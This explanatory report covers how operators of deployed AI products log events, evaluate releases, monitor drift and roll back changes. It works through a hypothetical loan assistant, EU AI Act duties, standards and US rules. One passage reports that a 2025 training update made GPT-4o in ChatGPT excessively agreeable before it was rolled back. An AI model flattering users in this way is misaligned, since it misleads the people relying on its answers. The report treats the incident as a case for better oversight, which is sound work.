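# Evidence capture, evaluation results, rollback and monitoring in deployed AI systems

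## What a deployed AI product consists of and what the four mechanisms do

A deployed AI product is a software service in which an AI model does part of the work for real users, such as answering customers' questions, writing code or sorting job applications. Its operator needs four mechanisms. Evidence capture records what the system did, so that the operator can check a given case. Evaluation measures how a particular version of the product performs on tests. Monitoring measures how the product behaves in use, and rollback returns it to an earlier version when a change makes it worse. Software companies had forms of all four long before today's language models. They are harder to build for AI products, mostly because they must track a system that is larger and less stable than the model's name suggests.

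A hypothetical lender uses an AI assistant to read loan applications and recommend approving each one, declining it or referring it for a closer look. The assistant handles 20,000 applications a day. Each application produces 12 logged events of 4 kB, which makes 240,000 events and 960 MB of log a day. Human reviewers overturn 2% of the recommendations, or 400 a day. The lender's engineers have a new version ready, but nobody at the company knows yet whether it would raise that share to 3%, or 600 a day. The EU AI Act imposes its most extensive duties on certain uses of AI, including credit scoring of individuals, so a regulator may ask how the assistant handled a particular application.

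### The parts of a release

The lender's staff probably call the assistant by the name of the model inside it. Strictly speaking, a model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that were set during training, and it cannot process a loan application by itself. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the other parts of a hosted system, including the hardware and the routing that sends each request to a particular machine. A release is one identified combination of the model and these other parts that a company makes available to users.

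| Part | What it does | In the lender's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn input text into probabilities for the next piece of text | A language model that the lender rents from a supplier |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of every request | The lending rules and the format of a recommendation |
| Settings | Control how much chance enters the choice of words and how long the model reasons | Values that the lender's engineers choose |
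| Retrieval data | Supplies documents that the software looks up and adds to the request | The current lending policy |
| Tools | Let the model call other programs | A credit-file lookup and an affordability calculator |
| Safety filters | Block or alter unacceptable inputs and outputs | A check for reasons that mention an applicant's religion |
| Serving software | Routes requests, runs the model and manages the conversation | The supplier's servers and the lender's own code |

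A change to any row can change what users get. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to Claude Code, its coding assistant, in March and April 2026, none of which altered the model's weights. On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. Users found the product less intelligent, and the company restored the old default on April 7. On March 26 it shipped code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from a conversation that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant kept working without a record of why it had taken earlier steps. On April 16 the company added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on April 20. Developers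 who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software, were using a different release and saw no effect.

Serving software alone can do similar damage. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error in August 2025 sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, until a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A second fault put stray Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third, in a compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions), sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options.

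The model's weights can also change without a change in the product's name. In April 2025 an OpenAI training update made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and the company rolled the update back within four days. The model was labelled GPT-4o throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that users could not tell which version they were talking to, and researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

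### How the four mechanisms depend on one another

Evidence capture begins with an event log, an automatic, time-stamped record of what the system did. Events from the same request or task share an identifier and together form a trace. For the lender, a trace consists of the 12 events from one application.

Suppose an applicant whom the lender turned down in January complains in June. The trace may still hold the assistant's recommendation and its reasons, but the lender has since rewritten the system prompt twice and replaced the lending policy in the retrieval data. Unless each event carries a release identifier, an engineer can read what the assistant wrote but cannot tell which prompt and policy it used. The Grok chatbot on the social network X shows why the prompt version should be recorded. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three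 incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached Grok's users. At the time, two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

An evaluation runs a release on prepared cases and scores the results. A company can act on the scores with a release gate, a rule that blocks a release unless it meets stated results. A score applies only to the release that was tested. Ristea and Mavroudis split a claim like "this system has property P" into two assertions, that somebody tested some configuration and found P, and that the system's name still refers to that configuration. The second can become false while the first stays true. They call the claim "unbound" when others can't later reliably recover the configuration from the name. If the lender tests its new release on Monday and edits the system prompt on Tuesday, Monday's score doesn't cover the version customers will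 use.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines monitoring as any measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation. One target of monitoring is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy. Detecting a change requires a baseline. A reader can't interpret a count of 600 overturned recommendations in a day without knowing that the usual number is 400, and that baseline applies to only one release. When the count rises, the first thing to check is whether the release changed that week. If it did not, the applicants may have changed, or the reviewers may have become stricter.

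To roll back, the lender needs the complete earlier release and a signal that it is time to return to it. Keeping the release complete is the difficult part, because an old system prompt is of limited use if somebody has overwritten the lending policy that went with it or the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

Anthropic's trouble in 2025 shows how weak links between these mechanisms can delay a fix. Users began to complain in early August, but the company's evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load change. Staff did not at first connect the complaints to the change, and Anthropic admits that it "lacked a clear way to connect these to each of our recent changes". The fixes and rollbacks for its own API came between September 2 and 12, about a month after the first complaints,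 even though the company had logs, tests, monitoring and the means to reverse a change.

### What carries over from ordinary software

The four mechanisms come from the way companies run conventional software. According to Rao and colleagues, by about 2008 developers were converging on DevOps, a practice that combines writing software with running it and builds automated tests and monitoring into the whole cycle. MLOps later adapted DevOps to machine-learning systems. More recently, firms have proposed LLMOps for language models and AgentOps for agents, which are systems that act through tools over many steps. Version numbers, automated tests and staged releases come from this tradition, and the lender should use them. Rao and colleagues warn, however, that the inherited tools supply only a small part of what advanced AI systems need. Three differences account for much of the gap.

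Outputs vary for the same input. A language model assigns a score z to every candidate token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random with a probability proportional to e^(z/T). T is a setting called temperature, and lowering it concentrates the draw on the top candidates. This does not remove all the variation, because the scores themselves fluctuate. Chauvin and colleagues explain that servers process requests in batches, where the other requests affect the arithmetic, and that successive requests may run on different hardware.

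A single pass or failure on a test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a conventional program. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tried 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, running each three to five times. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed a check for safe encoding the next day. They suspect that the supplier made an unannounced change. They may be right, but identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another during the same small, manual trial, so a single failure cannot confirm this. The lender has the same problem with its new release. On 100 test applications, it should expect two overturned recommendations from the old release and, if the fear is justified, three from the new one, but chance alone often produces a difference that small.

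A language model's errors are also harder to detect than those of a conventional program, which often crashes or returns an error code when it fails. A model that misreads a payslip will still produce a sensible-looking recommendation to decline, on time and in the right format, but with the wrong income figure. The recommendation will pass checks on speed and format, so a person or another program has to compare it with the payslip to find the error. The lender therefore learns more from the rate at which recommendations are overturned than from any measure of uptime, although that rate does not include errors the reviewers miss.

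The third difference is that the lender does not control the most important part of its product. In ordinary software, a company that builds on someone else's code picks a version, tests it and decides when to move to the next. Chishti and colleagues observe that this does not hold for hosted language models, because the supplier can change a model's behaviour without changing its address or version name.

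Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens. OpenAI has attached a code to some API responses and says it identifies the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt with fixed settings to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and collected 69,600 of these codes. The most stable name, a GPT-4o snapshot with a fixed date, still returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of responses. The code therefore cannot serve as a release identifier, but the variation does not show that the answers changed, because OpenAI has never documented exactly what the code covers.

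Chauvin and colleagues looked at behaviour instead. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which software reaches a model) from 10 providers and compared the probabilities returned for the first token of the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them among the 19 OpenAI endpoints. This suggests that many of the changes in OpenAI's codes may be harmless, although the test took place in 2025, before the fingerprint study. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, where customers might have expected the most stability. No provider confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. The average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so a lender that depends on one endpoint should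 plan for roughly one unannounced change a year, although the rate varies widely between suppliers.

A customer can at least watch for such changes. The hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but it works only if the supplier returns probabilities. On one large gateway, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents another method that needs no access to the model's internals, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. If the lender detects a change, it can return to the supplier's earlier weights only if the supplier still offers them, whereas it can restore its own prompt, settings and documents at any time.

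### Debugging logs and evidence

Most companies already keep logs, but debugging logs alone do not solve the evidence problem, because engineers write them for themselves. A typical entry might note that a model call succeeded in 2.1 seconds. The engineers may keep only a sample of these entries, change their wording from month to month and delete them after two weeks. This does no harm as long as the readers are colleagues who know the system and have no reason to doubt one another.

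An evidence record is a log entry or test result with enough structure for an auditor, a regulator or a court to check what happened, under which release and when, without relying on the lender's word. For one loan application, it includes the release identifier, the documents and credit data that the assistant used, its recommendation, and the reviewer's decision. The set of records has to be complete, because a missing record could be the one that matters, and tamper-evident, so that later alteration can be detected. Tallam (2026) writes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that "Audit is not logging tagged for compliance". On this view, a company designs its evidence for the auditor, the regulator and the incident responder from the start. Tallam has tested the core of such a design in a reference implementation but not yet against live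 agents, so the distinction between audit and logging is better supported than any particular way of implementing it.

Besides requiring storage, keeping evidence puts people's privacy at risk. The lender's records will contain people's incomes and debts, and the risk grows with each additional person who can read them. But restricting access can make faults harder to investigate. Anthropic reports that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the 2025 faults.

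### Governance as a product function

Suppliers have begun to sell these mechanisms as features. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement*, from August 2026, describes a Microsoft architecture with four functions: policy, control, visibility and proof. Policies set requirements and classify risks. Controls turn them into rules that apply while the system runs, for example at a gateway that checks who is calling a model and how much they may use. Monitoring tools and evaluations make the system's behaviour visible, and audit converts the resulting data into proof for compliance and incident investigation. Microsoft divides the work into nine domains, from data governance to identity and access, and ties them to products such as Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and Purview, its data-governance service.

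Most of this fits easily under evidence capture, evaluation and monitoring. Rollback has no domain of its own, so a customer who buys the whole set still has to ask who stores earlier releases and who is allowed to restore one.

In November 2026 Microsoft added a dashboard that shows which of a customer's agents break the customer's policies. *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* reasonably argues that agents can finish their tasks and meet their targets while using a model that nobody approved. It is also possible that the lender's new release runs on an approved model with every required filter switched on, yet its reviewers overturn 600 recommendations a day instead of 400.

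## Finding out which legal duties apply

To find out what the law requires of its logs, tests, monitoring and rollback, a company has to establish its role, the risk class of its product, the duties that follow from these and the date they begin. Under the EU AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, the maker of a system has different duties from its user, and most duties apply only to high-risk systems. We assume here that the lender works in the EU and lends to private individuals.

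### Provider or deployer

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. A company that sells no software can still be a provider, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The lender wrote the system prompt, connected the credit-file lookup and loaded the lending policy, and its own staff use the result. It is therefore both provider and deployer, even though it rents the model. The model's supplier has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

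If the lender had bought a finished credit-scoring product, the vendor would be the provider, but the lender could still become the provider later. Under Article 25, a company takes on that role when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. Since July 2026, Article 25 has also specified what the original provider owes the new one, including sufficient technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A lender that wants to turn a general office chatbot into a credit assistant should check for such a clause first.

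Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Article 25 does not mention notice of model changes, so the lender has to negotiate for it. Such notice matters because Chauvin and colleagues found suspected unannounced changes at an average rate of almost one a year per model endpoint. The lender has some leverage, because a breach of this part of Article 25 can now lead to a fine.

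### Whether the product is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that point 5 of the list includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect fraud. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines treat credit scoring as high-risk whatever else the system does, so adding a chat window or a document organiser would not take the lender's system out of the high-risk class.

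Only some AI systems used in lending are high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a tool that turns income and payment behaviour into a number to support a mortgage decision. Its examples outside the high-risk class include tools that explain the application form to customers, handle complaints after a decision, value collateral or monitor existing loans for signs of default. Systems that assess only companies are also outside the class, because the point covers only natural persons.

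The lender's assistant is still high-risk when humans review its recommendations. In its examples on public benefits, the Commission counts a system as high-risk even though it only recommends an outcome to a case handler. Article 6 exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, and the Commission applies this exemption to software that summarises medical reports for an official who must then review the information. A tool that only copied figures from payslips might qualify on similar grounds. However, the exemption never covers profiling, so a system that judges a person's finances from personal data and recommends declining the loan is unlikely to qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch, and authorities can request the document.

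For credit scoring, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. No independent assessor has to review the lender's assistant before it goes live, so a supervisor who examines it later will depend heavily on what the lender recorded.

### What the articles require

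The logging duty is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs have three purposes:

- They help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which it has undergone a substantial modification. The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.
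- They support the provider's monitoring of the system after launch.
- They allow the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

Only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has a minimum list of log contents. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified it. The lender has no such list and must use the three purposes to work out which fields it needs. The first purpose is hard to meet without a release identifier, because an engineer cannot find a substantial modification in a log that doesn't record when the system changed.

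Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervision agency, sets out the duties of both roles side by side in a non-binding guide to records. Six months leaves the lender little margin. The applicant it turned down in January complained in June, just inside that period, but by August the logs could already have been deleted. Financial institutions that are subject to EU governance rules must also keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires (artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces this duty for providers).

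The reference to control matters when a supplier runs part of the product. The lender controls the events its own code writes, but it may not have access to the record of which server or model build answered a request. If the lender needs that information, it can use the agreement under Article 25 to secure it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people assigned to human oversight must be able to do, including overriding or reversing an output and halting the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. For a loan assistant, a safe state presumably means that unfinished applications wait for a human. Leaving them marked "decline" would harm the applicants. With 20,000 applications arriving each day, the lender also needs to know who would work through the queue.

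Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu says robustness may be achieved through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a provider is free to choose other means. Article 9 is relevant to release gates because it requires tests before launch against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance.

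According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers and others in the supply chain. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

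The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to monitor the system in line with the instructions for use. If the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, it must inform the provider and the supervisor and suspend use. Serious incidents bring separate reporting duties with short deadlines. Many financial institutions can fulfil "the monitoring obligation" by complying with the governance rules of financial law. A cautious lender would not assume that this also exempts it from the duty to suspend use.

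The provider's monitoring duty is broader. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72* requires a documented system that actively collects and analyses performance data throughout the product's life, so that the provider can judge whether the product still complies. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. A lender that already has monitoring arrangements under financial-services law may add the required elements to them if the result protects people equally well.

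### No set log format and no duty to roll back

These articles do not prescribe a log format, so a provider may use plain text files, a database or a commercial tracing product, as long as the records serve the purposes in Article 12.

Rollback does not appear either, although it helps with several of the duties. If the lender's new release breaks the rules and the previous one did not, rolling back is probably the fastest way to bring the system into conformity under Article 20. A stored earlier release can also serve as a backup plan under Article 15, and it shortens applicants' wait after a stop under Article 14.

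Rollback doesn't help when the earlier release has the same fault. If the assistant has always misread the payslips of people with two jobs, the earlier release will misread them too. Article 26 also obliges a deployer to suspend use of the "system", and the Act doesn't divide systems into releases, so a supervisor might not accept a return to the old release as suspension. The lender therefore needs a working off switch as well as rollback. The power to reverse an output under Article 14 is separate from both because it applies to one applicant's result. A reviewer at the lender uses it about 400 times a day.

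### When the duties begin

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Parliament adopted its position on June 16, 2026, and the Council took its decision on June 29. The two presidents signed the text on July 8, and the Official Journal published it on July 24. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the original starting date.

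High-risk duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, such as a safety component of a medical device.

The new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all the articles above except Article 72, the provider's monitoring duty, which is in Chapter IX. The monitoring duty probably takes practical effect in December 2027 with the rest, because it concerns high-risk systems and Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, is among the postponed articles. Read literally, however, the Act has imposed the monitoring duty since August 2026.

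The same regulation removed the Commission's duty to adopt a binding template for the Article 72 monitoring plan, with a list of required elements, by February 2, 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. One reason the European Parliament and Council give is that a provider can then fit the plan to its own organisation. The plan is still compulsory. The lender will have three months between the guidance and the deadline, which is little time for a company that has not started measuring anything.

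If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the new date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.) This exemption is more useful for a device that stays the same for ten years than for the lender's assistant. The regulation does not define a significant change in design. The lender might argue that a reworded system prompt isn't one, but it would have more trouble arguing that about a new model, and nobody has settled how to treat a change that the supplier made without telling anyone. To rely on the exemption, the lender would need a dated history of its releases, even though the exemption covers the Act's record-keeping rules.

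### The standards and their status

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the articles leave out. They are voluntary, but once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities then assume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees must show why. Without a cited standard, the company has to make its own case for each requirement.

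| Standard | Subject | Status | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management for providers | Published in July 2026 | Yes, since October 14, 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Draft, open for comment since May 28, 2026; publication forecast for May 30, 2027 | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging in general | Final draft | No |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first standard supporting the Act. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in July that the standard would give companies a presumption of conformity, but the presumption could apply only once the standard was cited. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation to October 14, following Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, which is the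 subject of Article 17. A lender that follows it can show an orderly process for testing and documenting the assistant, but gains no presumption that the assistant's logs satisfy Article 12.

Two draft standards cover logging, and Smith (2026) describes their roles in *Two standards, one architecture*. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it contains common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and maps it to the Act. A company that followed only the international standard would have a sensible design but no presumption of conformity with the Act.

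CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework*, which may still change, defines traceability as the ability of an authority or provider to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log without a release identifier would almost certainly fail this definition, which mentions versions more directly than Article 12 does.

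The draft also makes the amount of logging depend on the harm the provider has identified. Where harm is irreversible, the company must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. It is arguable whether a wrongly refused mortgage is irreversible, because the applicant can apply again next month but may have lost the house by then.

### Whether the postponement helped

The European Parliament and Council argue for the delay on the grounds that companies could not prepare properly for August 2026. They point to late standards and to member states that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities, and conclude that the original date would have raised costs without justification. The delay to the logging standard supports their argument. CEN had scheduled the draft to go out for comment in February 2025, but it went out more than fifteen months late. A provider that had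 to comply in August 2026 would have built its logs before reading the standard.

The argument against delay is that people affected by these systems go without protection in the meantime. In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules while the technology changes so quickly, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties. Each month of delay also lets more systems into service under the old terms, and a private company's system can stay under those terms indefinitely if its design does not change significantly.

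The timing of the reform also rewarded companies for not preparing. The final text appeared nine days before the old deadline, so careful providers had to prepare for a date that then no longer applied, while those that had waited lost nothing.

The argument for delay is persuasive for duties that depend on a technical standard, such as one defining a sufficient log. It is much weaker for the six-month retention rule, which any company with data storage could have followed in 2026. The extra time will help only if the standard appears on schedule. Publication on May 30, 2027 would leave the lender six months to adapt, and the Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal before following it gave any presumption of conformity. Even if the lender writes its policies later, it has a practical reason to start logging now, because it cannot go back and record past applications.

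### The United States

US federal law has no general equivalent of the Act's high-risk duties. The newest state laws apply to developers of the largest models. A lender's duties come mostly from older credit law and bank supervisors.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

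Neither law applies to the lender. The lender can read its supplier's published reports, but they describe only the model, not the lender's release.

Guidance from bank supervisors is more relevant to the lender. From 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency expected banks to validate their models independently, monitor them in use and compare their predictions with outcomes. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a revised version that excludes generative and agentic AI. If an American bank uses both a conventional scoring formula and a language-model assistant, the current model-risk guidance therefore covers only the formula. The bank is still responsible for controlling the assistant's risks, and the older methods of validation and outcome analysis remain a reasonable place to start.

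An American lender's firmest duties come from rules that don't mention AI. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires creditors to give rejected applicants the specific reasons on request, and generally to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, more than four times the AI Act's minimum. The regulation applies whether the recommendation came from a person, a formula or a language model.

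NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, although a customer can require it by contract. It comes closer than the AI Act to describing rollback. It recommends mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, and monitoring plans that include recovery and change management.

### From duty to evidence

A supervisor with the power to inspect logs and release histories can establish far more than written procedures show, and will want to see more than a policy. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that many mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that these cover the AI system in question and that somebody knows how to retrieve its logs. It also says that an organisational chart is not enough to show oversight, which needs a named reviewer with the authority to intervene and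 a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

The table applies this test to the lender in its double role as provider and deployer.

| Article | Duty | Mechanism | Evidence the lender can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test before launch against thresholds fixed in advance | Evaluation and release gate | Dated results that carry the release identifier, and proof that the thresholds came first |
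| 12 | Record events automatically | Event log | The complete 12-event trace of an application that the supervisor picks |
| 14 | Let people override and stop the system | Review screen and off switch | Reviewers' decisions, including the 400 overturned recommendations a day, and the record of the last stop test |
| 15 | Declare accuracy and withstand faults | Evaluation and backup plan | An accuracy figure for the current release and the result of a rehearsed failure |
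| 19 and 26 | Keep logs for at least six months | Storage under the lender's control | A six-month-old trace, retrieved while the supervisor waits |
| 20 | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Rollback and off switch | Times of detection, decision and restoration, with the notices sent |
| 25 | Agree with suppliers on information and access | Supplier contract | The signed terms and any notices of model changes |
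| 26 | Monitor use and suspend it if a risk appears | Alerts and off switch | Alert thresholds and the name of the person who may suspend use |
| 72 | Collect and analyse performance data | Monitoring | The monitoring plan, the daily rate of overturned recommendations for each release, and the decisions that followed |

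## Deciding what to record

Article 12 sets three purposes for the lender's logs but doesn't specify any fields, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out. The lender has to choose them before it knows which applications will lead to complaints. The best way is to start with the questions a complaints handler, engineer or supervisor might ask about one application, then work back to the fields that would answer them.

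### From questions to fields

aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* sets out a five-step procedure for this. The provider defines the system's purpose, conditions of use and planned changes, then lists the situations that could create a risk or amount to a substantial modification. It works out how to recognise each situation, decides what to log for it, and builds the logging and the reports. When deciding what to log, it asks its developers whether existing logs already capture the relevant events, and weighs the cost of new ones.

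Suppose the lender lists the risk that its assistant misreads the income of people with two jobs. The lender could not detect this error from a log of final recommendations. It would also need to record the payslips and the income figure that the model took from them.

The procedure covers only risks that somebody has thought of, so the lender also needs a basic set of fields for every application. Two lists can help check that set. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft ISO/IEC 24970 standard calls for logging during routine operation, during automated monitoring and when people intervene, and it covers errors, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, checks for a system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags, and counts a missing link to the system's version as a gap.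 This list is the framework's own interpretation of the Act.

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Trace ID, application number, and the user or service that made the request |
| When did each step happen? | Start and end time in one time zone, and the step that triggered it |
| Which release acted? | Release hash, settings, model name requested and model name returned |
| What did the system see? | Full input, or its hash and storage location; ID, version and passage of each retrieved document |
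| What did it do? | Output; each tool's name, version, arguments and result; whether the action succeeded; errors and retries |
| What did the filters do? | Filter version, decision, and the text before and after any change |
| Who gave permission? | Each delegation, with its limits and expiry |
| Who intervened? | Reviewer ID, what the screen showed, decision, reason and time |
| What was the outcome? | Final decision, reasons sent to the applicant, later corrections |

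A hash is a short string that a program calculates from data, and it changes if the data changes. The lender calculates the release hash from a manifest, a file that lists every part of the release with its version. The lender never has the supplier's weights, so it cannot hash them, and the manifest can identify the model only by name. For each model call, the lender should also record the model name that the supplier returned.

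### The trace of one declined application

On January 14 an applicant asks for €13,500 over 36 months, which would cost €420 a month. All 12 events have the trace ID `4f9ac2`, the application number `LN-20417` and the release hash `b71e05` (real identifiers are longer).

| | Time (UTC) | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02.1 | Application received | Form and two payslips, each with its hash and storage location |
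| 2 | 09:14:02.3 | Input filter, v9 | No hidden instructions found in the documents; text unchanged |
| 3 | 09:14:02.6 | Retrieval | Lending policy v14, section 3.2 (debt payments may take up at most 40% of net income); income guide v6, section 1 |
| 4 | 09:14:03.0 | Model call | Input hash and location; model names requested and returned; temperature 0; output: request for the credit file |
| 5 | 09:14:04.2 | Credit-file lookup, v3 | Argument: applicant's reference; result: €610 a month in existing debt payments; succeeded |
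| 6 | 09:14:05.0 | Model call | Same fields as event 4; output: net income of €2,450, request for the affordability calculator |
| 7 | 09:14:06.4 | Affordability calculator, v5 | Arguments: €2,450, €610 and €420; result: 42.0%; succeeded |
| 8 | 09:14:06.6 | Model call | Same fields as event 4; output: decline, because debt payments exceed 40% of net income |
| 9 | 09:14:08.1 | Output filter, v4 | No mention of religion or other protected characteristics; text unchanged |
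| 10 | 10:31:40 | Reviewer R-17 opens the case | Screen shows the recommendation, the reason and a link to the payslips |
| 11 | 10:32:25 | Reviewer's decision | R-17 upholds the recommendation; payslips not opened; no comment |
| 12 | 10:32:27 | Letter sent | Template v8 with the reason from event 8; delivery confirmed |

In June the applicant complains that the lender ignored a second job. The second payslip shows another €400 a month, which brings monthly income to €2,850. Debt payments would take up 36.1% of that, which is within the limit.

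The trace also helps locate the error. The calculator worked correctly, but the model gave it only the income from the first payslip. The retrieval step had not supplied section 4 of the income guide, which explains how to add up income from several jobs, and the reviewer did not open the payslips. If the lender had kept only events 1, 8 and 12, its staff would have an application, a reason and a matching letter, but no record of where the figure came from.

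### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Engineers usually build a trace from spans. A span records one piece of work, with a name, a start and end time, and attributes such as the model's name. It also has the trace ID, its own ID and the ID of its parent, the span that started it. An engineer can use the parent IDs to arrange the spans in a tree and see that the credit-file lookup was part of the assistant's run, and use the start and end times to work out how long the lookup took.

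When one service calls another, it sends the trace ID and the parent span's ID in a request header. If a service drops the header, the trace splits in two. Human review can also split the trace. R-17 opened the case 77 minutes after the assistant finished, when the tracing software had probably already closed and exported its spans. The lender's review screen therefore has to store the trace ID with the case and add it to the reviewer's events.

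OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for recorded data, so that a company can change tools without rewriting its logging code. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* standardises attribute names and requires the record of each model call to include the operation and the provider. It also requires the requested model if available, and recommends recording the model that answered, the temperature and the token counts. The recorded provider name is only a best guess, and may be wrong when a gateway passes requests on to another company.

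System prompts, messages, retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results are recorded only if developers opt in. Even in the OpenAI instrumentation, which Greptime (2026) considers the most mature, developers have to turn on the capture of prompts and answers. With the default settings, the lender would learn that its assistant made three model calls and two tool calls in six seconds without an error, but not the income figure, the policy section or the reason for declining.

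For production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content separately and putting a reference to it on the span. The lender could then let engineers see timings without showing them people's incomes. As of April 2026, the conventions did not define a common form for these references. They also included an ID and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but no version. The lender has to add the version itself to know which version of the lending policy the assistant read.

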